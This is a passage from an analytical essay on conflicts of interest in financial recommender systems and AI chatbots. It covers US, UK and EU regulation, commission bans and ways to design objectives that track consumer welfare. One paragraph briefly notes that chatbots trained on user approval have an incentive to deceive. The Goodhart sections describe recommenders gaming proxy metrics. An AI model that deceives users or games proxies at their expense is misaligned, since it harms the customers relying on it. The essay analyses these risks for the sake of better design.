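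Critics also objected that the SEC was discarding disclosure, the basis of both the Advisers Act duty and much of Regulation Best Interest. This objection is less persuasive, because the experiments with conflicted advisers give little reason to think disclosure reliably protects people. Critics also questioned the SEC's legal authority. Their case grew stronger in June 2024, when a federal appeals court struck down separate rules on private funds and narrowly interpreted one of the powers the SEC was relying on here.

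The SEC never adopted the rules. It withdrew them, along with 13 other proposals, in *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), a notice dated 12 June and effective from 17 June. The SEC did not judge the idea itself. It said that it did not intend to issue final rules and would issue a new proposal if it returned to the subject.

A narrower rule, such as one covering only systems that rank products or prompt customers to act, might have survived the complaint about spreadsheets while still requiring firms to fix harmful conflicts. American law currently has no general requirement that a financial firm test whether its software optimises for the firm at the customer's expense.

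### Good outcomes in the United Kingdom

In the UK, the FCA's Consumer Duty has required firms since July 2023 to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. As Mills summarises the duty, products must meet customers' needs and offer fair value, and firms must communicate in a way that lets people make informed decisions.

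The Duty covers credit as well as investments. A UK comparison site that introduces borrowers to lenders generally needs FCA authorisation as a credit broker, so it would owe the Duty to someone in our cardholder's position. Suppose the site ranked by expected commission and its records showed that borrowers who took the loan saved $40 when they could have saved $840. The site would struggle to argue that it was helping them pursue their objectives.

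The Duty doesn't make every firm a fiduciary. A firm may still earn commission and sell its own products. The test is what a reasonable firm would do, so one bad result doesn't prove a breach. Customers can't sue a firm directly for breaching the Duty, but they can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes without a court.

A second British rule, the Senior Managers Regime, makes individuals responsible for a recommender's objective. Named executives are responsible for particular parts of a firm and must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches there. The law firm WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) lists the lack of a clearly identified manager for AI among the failings that could lead to enforcement. The firm remains responsible even when it buys the system from someone else, so a bank whose recommender is optimized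 for sales can't blame the vendor that trained it.

Mills thinks both regimes work well while AI only recommends and a person decides, but less well as agents begin to act for customers. A customer who agreed once to let an agent manage her savings may not understand the thousands of small decisions that follow, and she may lose money before she knows anything is wrong. Firms would also find it harder to distinguish a personalized price that reflects her needs from one that simply takes more of her money.

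The FCA does not plan extra rules for AI and relies on these existing ones. In November 2026 it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the regulator's reminder that obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. This is clear enough for a bank but less helpful for a company that the FCA doesn't regulate.

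### Are chatbots inside the perimeter?

The regulatory perimeter is the line between activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation and those that don't. In the UK, the Treasury sets it and the FCA can recommend changes. A company needs authorisation if it carries on a listed activity, such as advising on investments, in relation to a listed product and by way of business. Mills describes acting by way of business as acting continuously and for commercial purposes. The type of company doesn't matter, so a dentist who sold investment advice would need authorisation.

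By this test, a chatbot that tells a subscriber to buy a particular fund looks a lot like an adviser. But according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA holds that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it.

In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Gareth Fatchett (2026), of the law firm FS Legal Solicitors, disputes the FCA's view that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. He thinks this view deserves serious scrutiny, though he concedes that there are "genuine legal complications".

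The argument for including chatbots in the rules on financial advice is that a user who types in her income, debts and plans and gets back the name of a fund has received something very close to a personal recommendation, and the company may charge her for the service. The argument against is that the company set out to build a general tool, which also writes poems and fixes code. It may never have offered financial advice, and nobody there chose the fund. If every general tool that could discuss money needed a licence, providers might block the subject, and people with nowhere else to turn would lose that help.

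The second argument weakens as a provider designs for finance. Once it connects users' bank accounts, adds a money-management feature or takes payment from lenders for referrals, it can hardly claim that its financial recommendations are accidental. Mills expects this kind of pressure as subscriptions, referral deals and paid placement develop outside the regulatory perimeter before the rules cover them.

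The present line also puts regulated firms at a disadvantage to unregulated chatbots. A regulated firm without full permission to advise can now offer targeted support, meaning suggestions designed for a group of people with similar characteristics, but it can't tailor a suggestion to one person without giving full regulated advice. A chatbot outside the perimeter can tailor its answer to everything the user has told it. Regulated firms told the review that this was unfair, and International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* quotes PIMFA, the trade body for advisers and wealth managers, asking for a level playing field. The complaint is accurate, although those firms have a commercial interest in burdening a rival.

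Mills's first recommendation, in July 2026, was that the FCA consider a review of general-purpose language models outside the perimeter and finish it within three to six months. The FCA would then decide whether to amend its guidance, ask the government to move the line, or leave things alone. In the longer term, Mills wants the FCA to seek wider powers of three kinds:

- The critical third parties regime lets financial regulators oversee suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Mills would extend it beyond such systemic risks.
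- The designated activities regime lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring full authorisation.
- The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act gives the competition authority powers over digital markets and consumer protection, which Mills would give directly to the FCA and other sector regulators.

The designated activities regime seems the best fit for recommenders. The Treasury could, for example, designate the ranking of credit products for individuals. A chatbot company would then have to follow rules on commissions whenever it ranked those products, without needing a licence for everything else it does.

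The FCA has so far chosen a lighter approach. In a speech on 19 October, Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, said the regulator was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work. Grice (2026), in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, quotes Rusu calling on AI providers to explain the limits of their models' financial advice through "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". EconoTimes reports that the FCA set no deadline for these disclaimers. The FCA also published examples of good and poor practice, which add no new requirements.

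Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Professional Adviser also reports that Rusu had likewise said the answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear.

A clearer boundary would help, since many people don't know which side of it they are on. But adding a disclaimer doesn't change the recommender's objective, so a chatbot that learned to favour a sponsor's loan will continue to favour it.

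### European rules

Like the US, the European Union applies different standards to investments and credit. For investments, the main law is MiFID II, a directive that has applied since 2018. A firm that gives investment advice must recommend only suitable products and act in the client's best interests. If it calls its advice independent, it can't keep commissions from product makers. Other advisers can keep commissions that improve the quality of the service and don't interfere with their duty to the client.

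A European robo-adviser can choose which standard applies to its objective by deciding whether to call itself independent. An independent adviser must give up commission entirely. One that doesn't claim independence can keep commission but must show that the payments didn't distort its ranking, which is much harder for an outsider to check.

The European Commission proposed to tighten this in its Retail Investment Strategy of May 2023 by banning commissions on sales made without advice and requiring advisers to recommend the most cost-efficient products among those that suit the client. The second rule would have settled the case of the two identical funds. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal that replaced the ban with stricter conditions for commissions. The deal gives countries and firms a long time to adapt their laws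 and practices, so the new rules were not yet binding in December 2026.

A new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many small and interest-free ones that the old rules left out. A lender or broker must tell the consumer whether it is giving advice. If so, it must ask about her finances and needs, consider a sufficiently large number of the products in its range, and act in her best interests. It must also tell her when it has personalised an offer by automated processing of her data.

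A European site that advised our cardholder would therefore have to recommend the balance transfer if it was in the range. A site that only listed both products, and told users so, would not have this duty, but it would still have to disclose payments for ranking a product higher, because EU consumer law prohibits search results that hide them. Such a payment can be a higher commission on each sale.

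The EU's AI Act, which applies to every kind of product, has since February 2025 banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour with the same actual or likely harm. Both bans apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so a provider can break them even if it only set its system to get more clicks.

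The thresholds are high, though. Putting the 18% loan first is poor service, but an ordinary ranked list isn't obviously a manipulative technique, and a missed saving of $800 may not count as significant harm. The ban better fits a system that learns to identify people in financial distress and sends them ruinous loan offers when they are least able to refuse.

### What happened when regulators banned commissions

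Some governments have banned the commissions that create the conflict of interest, rather than regulating how advisers manage it. The UK banned them on retail investment advice from the end of 2012, so clients now pay advisers directly. The Netherlands banned them in 2013 for mortgages, life insurance and other complex products, and extended the ban to investment services in 2014.

The bans reduced the influence of commissions. A 2014 review by the consultancy Europe Economics for the FCA found that advisers sold fewer of the products that had paid high commissions. A 2018 Dutch government evaluation was also broadly favourable about the effect on advice, but acknowledged that some households were unwilling to pay a fee.

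The main argument against a ban is that it leaves poorer people without advice. For example, suppose advising a client costs an adviser £1,000, whatever the client's wealth, and commissions are 3%.

| Amount invested | Commission at 3% | Result with commissions | Result with a £1,000 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200,000 | £6,000 | Gets advice | Gets advice and saves £5,000 |
| £50,000 | £1,500 | Gets advice | Would save £500, but may refuse to pay up front |
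| £10,000 | £300 | Adviser loses money | Fee is 10% of the investment |

The ban may hurt only the person in the middle. She was already paying £1,500 without noticing, and a visible bill for £1,000 puts her off getting advice. The person with £10,000 does badly with or without the ban. An adviser working on commission can afford to see her only by recommending a product that pays more than 10% commission, and she may be better off without that advice.

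There is some evidence that this happened in Britain. The Financial Advice Market Review, which the Treasury and the FCA ran in 2016, found that advisers were concentrating on wealthier clients and that many people couldn't afford advice or didn't want to pay for it. According to Mills, only about 9% of UK consumers now use traditional regulated advice.

It is hard to know how much of this the ban caused. The UK raised the qualifications advisers needed at the same time, which pushed some out of the business. Several large banks also cut back their advice to ordinary customers in those years, after expensive mis-selling cases. And the number of people who receive advice doesn't measure the quality of that advice.

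The argument is weaker for software. A recommender costs a lot to build but very little to run for each additional person, so a provider could serve someone with £10,000 for a few pounds a year. Banning commissions for recommenders would therefore be less likely to price out poorer people than the ban for human advisers was. Some of them would refuse to pay even a small fee, and free services funded by advertising might serve them instead, which would create another conflict of interest.

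A ban on commissions also leaves in-house conflicts alone, such as a bank's interest in recommending its own savings account.

### When an unlicensed chatbot recommends a loan

Suppose our cardholder asks a general-purpose chatbot what to do about her debt. It recommends the 18% loan and doesn't mention balance transfers. A year after taking the loan, she learns she could have saved another $800. Who owes her the $800?

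The lender probably faces little legal risk if it described the loan accurately and checked that the borrower could afford it, because that is most of what the law requires of a lender. The risk would be greater if the lender had paid for the recommendation, because the recommendation would start to look like the lender's own advertising. UK law restricts financial promotions by unauthorised companies unless an authorised firm approves them, and Mills wants the perimeter review to examine how this restriction applies inside a conversation.

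A consumer would find it easier to claim against a human adviser. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) points out that regulators built their rules around a licensed adviser who owes the client a duty of care and carries professional indemnity insurance, which pays for mistakes. In the UK, a client of an authorised firm can also go to the ombudsman. A chatbot user can rely on neither the insurance nor the ombudsman if the provider is outside the regulatory perimeter. In the FCA's April survey, only 40% of people recognised that advice on investment options from a general-purpose tool came with no formal route to redress.

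British law helps her in one respect, because advising a borrower on how to pay off a particular debt is itself a regulated activity, called debt counselling. Her question may therefore be closer to falling under regulation than one about which new card to get. It is still disputed whether a general-purpose tool carries on any such activity by way of business.

She could go to court instead. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave a passenger about bereavement fares. But that chatbot made a false statement about its own company's product, whereas the statement that the loan would save her $40 was true.

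Her best claim in English law might be negligence, but courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses unless the defendant took on responsibility for the advice. That test is much the same as asking whether a chatbot provider has given the kind of undertaking that creates a moral duty of loyalty. The disclaimers that the FCA has requested could count against her. A notice telling users not to rely on the chatbot for financial decisions may protect a few who read it, but it also lets the provider argue that nobody was entitled to rely on the chatbot.

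American law has a similar gap. The Advisers Act doesn't cover loans. The federal consumer finance statute covers companies that give financial advice on individual matters, so the CFPB or a state could argue that a chatbot provider is one of them and that it abused the borrower's reliance. This argument would be strongest if the provider had earned money from the loan. If the chatbot just gave bad advice, with no sponsor and no false statement, it is hard to see which federal rule the provider broke.

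The EU won't fill the gap soon. Its new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not losses from a bad loan. In 2025, the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability.

The result can look arbitrary, because if a UK bank puts the same language model in its own app and it writes the same sentence about the same loan, the bank is responsible for it under the Consumer Duty, a named executive is accountable, and the customer can complain to the ombudsman. The question of accountability becomes more urgent if an agent also signs her up for the loan. Rusu has promised to work with industry and AI companies on a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability, but the FCA has not given a date for it.

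## Writing an objective that tracks welfare

A provider that wants to act loyally still has to give its software something to maximise. The best candidate is the counterfactual benefit to the consumer:

benefit of showing X = expected value of her situation if she sees X − expected value if she sees nothing

In *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems*, Heymann, Vasile and Rohde (2024) build a recommender for a shopper who knows about only some of the products on sale and either picks the best of those or buys nothing. A recommendation tells her about one more product. It has value only if it changes her decision, and its value is the difference between her outcomes with and without the recommendation.

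The model always includes the option of buying nothing, which has a value of zero. Without that option, a ranking puts some product first even if every product on it is harmful. If a site could offer the cardholder with $4,000 of debt only the rewards card, with an expected loss to her of $7.20, it should show her no product. But zero only means "no change", which can itself be bad. A payday loan that costs $214 has a large benefit if the borrower would otherwise lose her car and then her job.

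The comparison also changes the ranking for people who are well informed. The balance transfer (option A) had an expected gain of $42, based on a 5% chance of acceptance. Suppose this cardholder has been reading about balance transfers and has a 4% chance of getting one unaided. Showing her the offer adds one percentage point, worth $8.40. Suggesting that she repay $500 from idle cash (option D) is still worth $12, so D should now rank first. To estimate the baseline, a provider has to withhold the recommendation from some people at random.

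The benefit is measured in dollars, but it can include things other than money. The money equivalent of a feature is the sum that would leave the person just as well off without it. The homeowner who knowingly gave up $150 a year to owe less must value owing less at $150 a year or more, so prepaying her mortgage scores at least as well as saving. An application form that she would pay $20 to avoid lowers the score by $20.

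### Four ways to let revenue in

In the card debt example, ranking by benefit alone earned the provider $7.50 per person, compared with $16 for ranking by commission. A provider that wants to recover some of that difference can include revenue in the ranking in several ways.

In the weighted sum that illustrated the SEC's proposal, the 18% loan (option B) overtook the balance transfer only when *k*, the weight on expected commission, passed about 4.75. B's lender can lower that threshold by raising its commission. If it doubles the commission to $800, the expected commission rises from $16 to $32, and the threshold falls to 40.4/24.5, or about 1.65. A provider with a *k* of 2 would then switch from the balance transfer to B, although the loan is no better than before. The lender will probably try to recover the extra commission from borrowers.

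With a welfare floor, the provider discards every option whose expected gain is below the best option's by more than a set tolerance, then picks whichever remaining option pays the provider most. A tolerance of $35 keeps A ($42) and D ($12), and the provider picks A because D pays nothing. A tolerance of $45 also keeps B ($1.60), and the provider picks B because it pays most. Under the $35 tolerance, B's lender can't qualify by paying more commission. It would have to cut the price of the loan until each borrower gained $175 instead of $40.

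A tolerance looks smaller than it is when it is stated in expected dollars. The $42 is an average that includes the 95% of people who ignore the offer. Someone who takes the loan under the $45 rule saves $40 when she could have saved $840.

The provider could also use commission only to break ties. If two balance transfers would each save her $840, listing the one that pays more commission first costs her nothing. But the provider has to decide what counts as a tie. If its estimates could be wrong by $50, it may treat any two options within $50 of each other as tied, which amounts to a welfare floor and gives it a reason to keep its estimates imprecise.

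Under exclusion, commission never enters the ranking. The provider still collects whatever the top product happens to pay.

The rules differ most when the cardholder doesn't qualify for the balance transfer:

| Rule | All four options open | A unavailable | B's lender doubles its commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, *k* = 1 | A | B | A |
| Weighted sum, *k* = 2 | A | B | B |
| Floor, tolerance $35 | A | B | A |
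| Floor, tolerance $45 | B | B | B |
| Tie-break only | A | D | A |
| Exclusion | A | D | A |

Without A, the best option is D, at $12. A *k* of 1 gives the loan a score of $17.60 and ranks it first, even though that value of *k* sounds fair. The $35 floor also fails, because it now allows anything better than a loss of $23. Only the last two rules lead to a recommendation that she use her own cash. Exclusion is the easier of the two to audit because it doesn't require agreement on what counts as a tie. It still can't help with products that the provider never lists because their makers don't pay.

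Heymann and colleagues instead count revenue as part of welfare. The shopper gains her willingness to pay minus the price, and the retailer gains the price, so the total is her willingness to pay. This is a weighted sum with a *k* of 1 and the retailer's whole revenue in place of a commission. In simulations, ranking by this total produced over 30% more joint welfare than standard methods. The researchers used synthetic data because real sales records don't show how much people would have been willing to pay.

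Price still has some influence on their ranking, because they multiply each product's value by the chance that the shopper buys it, and a high price lowers that chance. This only protects shoppers who notice the price. The two identical funds that charge 0.6% and 0.1% a year are worth the same to an investor before fees, so if she ignores fees, the joint metric ranks them equally. The $100 a year she loses on the first fund counts as a gain to the seller. Heymann and colleagues do say that a designer must state whose interests the recommender serves. A joint metric may suit a shop whose customers all know it is selling to them, but a provider that has invited someone to rely on its advice shouldn't count the fees she pays as a benefit.

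The best-developed design rules for robo-advisers are less specific. In *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, Feng, Li and Liu (2025) propose five principles: fiduciary duty, advice that adapts as the client's life changes, technical robustness, fairness, and auditability. To meet the fiduciary duty, they want providers to keep engagement metrics out of the advice objective, offer only suitable and cost-effective products, and audit whether recommendations favour the provider. They say that a firm's targets must not "unduly prioritize" its own interests. Any of the four rules could meet that standard if its weight or tolerance were small enough.

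They praise Schwab Intelligent Portfolios' documentation as an example of good auditability. Three years earlier, Schwab had paid $187 million over the cash in those portfolios. Good records help a regulator find out how a system reached its advice, but they don't improve what the system maximises.

### Asking people what they want

Most people would agree that saving $840 is better than saving $40. Investments are harder to compare, because the better of two funds depends on how the investor feels about risk, when she needs the money, and what she refuses to own.

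The usual way to collect a client's preferences is a questionnaire. A chatbot can make the questions more flexible. In the user study *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), a chatbot keeps asking questions until it has covered a fixed list of preferences, such as industry and acceptable risk. But a model may not use all the answers when it recommends investments. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and a menu of 20 investment products. They varied age, income and the other details almost independently, then fitted a simpler statistical model to see which details predicted each portfolio.

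In most of the models, the client's own description of her risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income hardly mattered. The weight was spread more evenly in GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four. Making the models search the web first reduced the problem for some types of asset, but made different clients' portfolios more alike in three of the four models. Ross and Lo don't claim to know the right portfolio for anyone, but they argue that no sensible rule would depend almost entirely on one answer. This seems right, because someone who calls herself adventurous may still need the money for a house next spring.

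Some preferences work better as limits than as weights. A person who avoids interest for religious reasons doesn't want software to override that belief when the saving is large enough. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates hard rules, which disqualify a portfolio, from soft rules, which only lower its score. For the cardholder, a no-interest rule would remove the loan. The system should ask her whether the rule also removes a 0% transfer with a 3% fee, because that is her decision.

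A limit on losses needs a probability as well as an amount. Suppose an investor with $10,000 says she can't lose more than $1,000 in a year. If returns follow a bell curve, the growth fund from the earlier example (mean return 7%, standard deviation 18%) has about a 17% chance of exceeding her limit, and the steadier fund (4% and 6%) has about a 1% chance. The steadier fund qualifies if she accepts a 5% chance, but if she accepts no chance at all, she needs insured savings, because either fund could lose more than $1,000.

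### Separating temptation from lasting value

People can't always describe what they want, so providers also infer it from their choices. That method fails when people err in the same direction, as when an investor keeps buying a hot stock that he would reject on reflection. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, try to correct for these errors by adding a second kind of evidence.

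One model gives every item two scores for each person: enrichment, its lasting value to them, and temptation, its immediate appeal. People's choices and later ratings both depend on a weighted mix of the two. The key assumption is that people put more weight on enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose it.

In a hypothetical example, a budgeting app can show a user either a pension review or a one-tap transfer into savings. She weights lasting value at 0.25 and temptation at 0.75, and does whatever scores highest on those weights.

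| | Lasting value | Temptation | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension review | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| One-tap savings transfer | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Trading crypto in another app | −4 | 5 | 2.75 |
| An early night | 7 | 1 | 2.5 |

If she would otherwise trade crypto, she ignores the pension review and ends up with −4, while the savings transfer gets her 5. If she would otherwise go to bed, which scores 7, the transfer leaves her worse off with 5, so the app should show her nothing. Anwar and colleagues prove that when the system knows all the scores and how likely each alternative is, the best strategy is always to show the item with the highest expected lasting value, including the value of what she does if she ignores it.

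The system can recover both scores from her behaviour if it knows the weights. Suppose her ratings put a weight of 0.75 on lasting value and 0.25 on temptation, and the savings transfer has a rating of 5.25 and a pull of 5.75. Solving the two resulting equations gives a lasting value of 5 and a temptation of 6. In practice the system also has to estimate the weights, and it needs a survey to find out how good people's alternatives usually are.

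The method did better than ranking by clicks or by ratings, both in simulations with 1,000 users and in simulations based on real film ratings. The simulated users behaved as the model assumes, so the tests can't show that real people do. Ratings can show that someone regrets an impulsive trade, but neither ratings nor surveys of financial well-being capture losses that people never discover.

### Systems that stay uncertain

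A questionnaire usually ends with a fixed label, such as "balanced investor", which the software then treats as fact. The software could instead track how uncertain the label is and ask more questions when the answer matters.

This idea comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which describes a type of game between a human and a robot that researchers now call an assistance game. Both get the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The human therefore has a reason to teach the robot, and the robot scores better by learning what the human wants, so nobody has to program curiosity as a separate goal.

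In one example, a human makes two items, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a staple at 51 cents and a paperclip at 49. If she were alone, she would make two staples. But a robot that saw this might well make 90 staples, worth $45.90 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she values them almost equally and make 50 of each, worth $50. She gives up two cents on her own items so that the robot's output is worth $4.10 more to her.

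When a robo-adviser generalises from an investor's first few choices, she can teach it well only if she knows what it will infer from them, so the provider should tell her.

A system can calculate how much a question is worth to an investor. Suppose it can't tell whether her risk aversion is 1 or 3 and thinks the two equally likely. In the earlier example, the growth fund was worth as much to her as a guaranteed return of 5.38% if her risk aversion is 1 and 2.14% if it is 3. The steadier fund was worth 3.82% and 3.46%. Without asking, the system should pick the growth fund, which averages 3.76%. If it asks and gets a true answer, it can pick the right fund each time and average 4.42%. The question is therefore worth 0.66 percentage points, or $66 a year on a $10,000 investment. On $100 it is worth 66 cents a year, which is probably too little for her to want to answer.

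*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to conversations. At each turn, the assistant decides whether to ask or act, and the user can correct it afterwards. An agent with permission to move money needs stronger grounds for acting, because the user's correction may come after a fee or a missed payment.

GUIDE is the closest thing to a working version for investments. It keeps 200 weighted guesses about how much the investor cares about features such as volatility and fees. After each answer, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit the answer. It then picks the question expected to remove the most uncertainty about how the investor would rank the portfolios, and a language model puts that question into plain English. The starting guesses come from a national survey of US investors. A developer must approve each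 rule drawn from the survey, such as one that links owning crypto to a taste for risk.

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five invented investors, played by another language model, with 75 portfolios to choose from. They measured regret, which is how much less utility the investor gets than she would from her best portfolio. GUIDE's average regret was 0.278 after one question and 0.038 after five. Two earlier systems began at 0.678 and 0.651, and their regret was still more than ten times GUIDE's at question five. More questions didn't always help GUIDE, since regret for the aggressive young investor and the cautious retiree fell quickly and then fluctuated. GUIDE also counts uncertainty about the whole ranking, so it could use a question to work out which portfolio comes 40th.

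The invented investors had fixed preferences in the mathematical form GUIDE assumes. Real people contradict themselves, and some will say what they think a sensible investor should say.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) points out that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive that comes from training a chatbot on users' approval, because the assistant's score depends on what the person really wants and not on the feedback she gives. But no log records what she really wants, so the designer has to supply a model of how wants turn into words and clicks. If that model is wrong, the assistant will draw wrong conclusions about her wants with great confidence. *AssistanceZero* also notes that planning under this much uncertainty is very hard to compute. Finally, the theory assumes that the assistant's reward is the same as the person's, which is no longer true if a firm adds its own commission to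 the reward.

### Outcomes that take years

A cardholder will know within a year whether a balance transfer helped, but the results of a pension choice take decades to appear. No provider can wait that long to train a model. The standard solution is a surrogate index, which predicts long-term outcomes from early ones. A provider first uses old records to learn how, for example, debt and savings after three months relate to wealth ten years later. It then runs a short experiment with the new recommender, measures the same early outcomes, and uses them to predict the recommender's effect after ten years.

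*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out what has to be true for this to work:

- Nothing except chance and known characteristics decides who gets the new recommender.
- The recommender affects the late outcome only through the early signs.
- The relationship between signs and outcome is the same in the experiment as in the old records.

The last two often fail. In past records, people who pay more than the minimum on their credit cards probably end up with less debt, so paying more looks like a good early sign. In *The semblance of success in nudging consumers*, Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a lender encourages larger payments by hiding the option to pay exactly the minimum automatically each month. Enrolment in that option fell from 36.9% to 9.6%, according to the study's working paper, and after six months 23% fewer cardholders paid only the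 minimum.

Debt did not fall significantly. Many people chose an automatic payment barely above the minimum, and those with automatic payments made fewer extra payments by hand. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues also found more missed payments, because some people didn't set up automatic payments at all. Training a recommender on the early sign would have rewarded this outcome as a success.

Such signs can mislead when a hidden cause affects both the sign and the outcome. People with spare income pay more than the minimum and also clear their debts, so the records exaggerate the effect of the higher payment itself. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that this causes long-term effects to be overestimated. The estimate can even have the wrong direction, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

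Signs of welfare become less reliable once a system starts maximising them. Suppose people with more in savings after 90 days do better in later life, and a provider makes the 90-day savings balance its objective. The recommender can raise that balance by telling the cardholder to keep her $500 in savings instead of repaying a debt at 24% interest. Her savings balance is then $500 higher than if she had repaid the debt, but she pays $120 a year in interest that she could have avoided.

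Technology companies have more experience with this problem than banks do. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed that changes that help in the short run rarely do harm in the long run. At Netflix, for example, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

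This is less reassuring for finance because two months is a short time in the life of a mortgage, and the outcomes were mostly business ones, such as how often users come back. The experts also named three exceptions: changes to content quality, aggressive attempts to make money from users, and pricing. A change to how loans are ranked could easily involve all three. When Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

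One participant described how teams can ruin a good indicator. If people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a team can send everyone a notification every seven days, and day-7 activity no longer predicts long-term use. The experts preferred simple indicators that managers can understand, and concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. For a financial recommender, the safest indicators are hard to improve without helping the customer, such as total interest paid across all of a person's accounts.

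### Why the top product disappoints

Even if a provider has the right target and an unbiased way to estimate it, the products it recommends will on average turn out worse than estimated, because it always picks the product with the highest estimate, and a high estimate is more likely to be an overestimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

A site might list one established card that reliably saves people $150 and ten new cards whose true savings average $100, with a standard deviation of $25. Because the site has little data on the new cards, its estimates of their savings have random errors with a standard deviation of $50. The highest of the ten estimates will average about $186, so the site will usually rank that card first, but its true saving will average only $117. Customers who follow the ranking will then save about $33 less than they would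 with the established card, even though nobody has cheated and each estimate is unbiased on its own.

The cure is to pull each estimate towards the average for similar products, and to pull harder when the data are poor:

cautious estimate = average + *r* × (estimate − average)

Here *r* is the share of the variation in estimates that reflects real differences. For the new cards it is 25²/(25² + 50²), or 0.2. The top card's cautious estimate is $100 + 0.2 × $86, or about $117, which is correct on average and leaves the established card in first place.

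Optimizing a measured proxy for welfare works when the proxy's errors are moderate. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models the true goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy and examines what happens as a system pushes the proxy higher. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the result depends on whether the true benefits or the errors have the heavier tail, meaning they are more prone to extreme values. Pushing harder continues to help if the benefits have the heavier tail, but it becomes useless and eventually harmful if the errors do, because the very highest scores are then nearly all mistakes.

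Extreme errors are common in finance, and some are deliberate. Suppose a fraudulent lender's figures imply a saving of $5,000. The formula above cuts that to $1,080, but the lender's product still ranks first. A provider therefore needs a further rule that treats an implausibly good product as a probable error and sends it to a person to check.

Cautious estimates also have drawbacks. A site that always lowers its estimates for new products may never learn which of them are good, and new lenders with better loans would struggle to get started. Small trials partly solve this problem, preferably with the provider covering any losses. Cautious estimates can also disadvantage people the provider knows little about, such as recent immigrants, because the system will tend to offer them whatever suits the average person.

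### Gains at other people's expense

So far the objective has treated each consumer separately, but sometimes one person's gain is another's loss. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, explains how this happens with products that have a low headline price and expensive extras.

Suppose a credit card costs a bank $50 a year per customer to run. It has no annual fee, but one customer in four forgets to pay on time and runs up $200 in late fees. Those fees cover the bank's cost for all four customers, so the three who pay on time get a free card at the expense of the one who forgets. A rival offers a card with a $50 annual fee and no late fees.

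If the rival paid to warn forgetful customers about the fees, it would gain no customers. Once they understand the problem, their best move is to keep the free card and set up automatic payments, which costs them nothing. Gabaix and Laibson conclude that hidden fees can survive even in a competitive market, because no seller profits from exposing them.

A recommender that maximised each person's benefit would tell the forgetful customer to automate her payments, a gain of $200, and would send careful customers to the free card. If only a few people used it, the bank's pricing would stay the same. If everyone did, the late fees would disappear and the bank would have to charge all four customers $50. The forgetful customer would end up $150 better off and each careful one $50 worse off. The total gain would be zero, but the provider would record a gain of $200 for every forgetful customer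 it helped.

That may still be an improvement, especially if forgetful customers are poorer. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so it counts four times as much to someone earning $25,000 as to someone earning $100,000. These weights don't change what the recommender should tell any one person, since they multiply the value of all that person's options by the same number. An adviser also has no duty to steer a careful client to the more expensive card for the benefit of strangers.

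The weights matter whenever a provider decides which errors to fix, because that means choosing between people. Cutting fees by 0.1% on a $500,000 portfolio saves $500 a year, while option D saves the cardholder $120. Training a model on raw dollars will therefore favor accuracy for the portfolio holder over accuracy for the cardholder. Feng and colleagues ask that clients with modest balances get the same analytical rigour as rich ones, and weighting dollars by income is one way to do that.

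Some losses fall on people who never use the system. Stray and colleagues give the example of driving directions that send traffic through quiet neighbourhoods. Recommendations that send thousands of investors into the same small stock could similarly harm whoever buys at the peak. A provider that counts only its own users' gains will miss these effects.

### Who would pay for it

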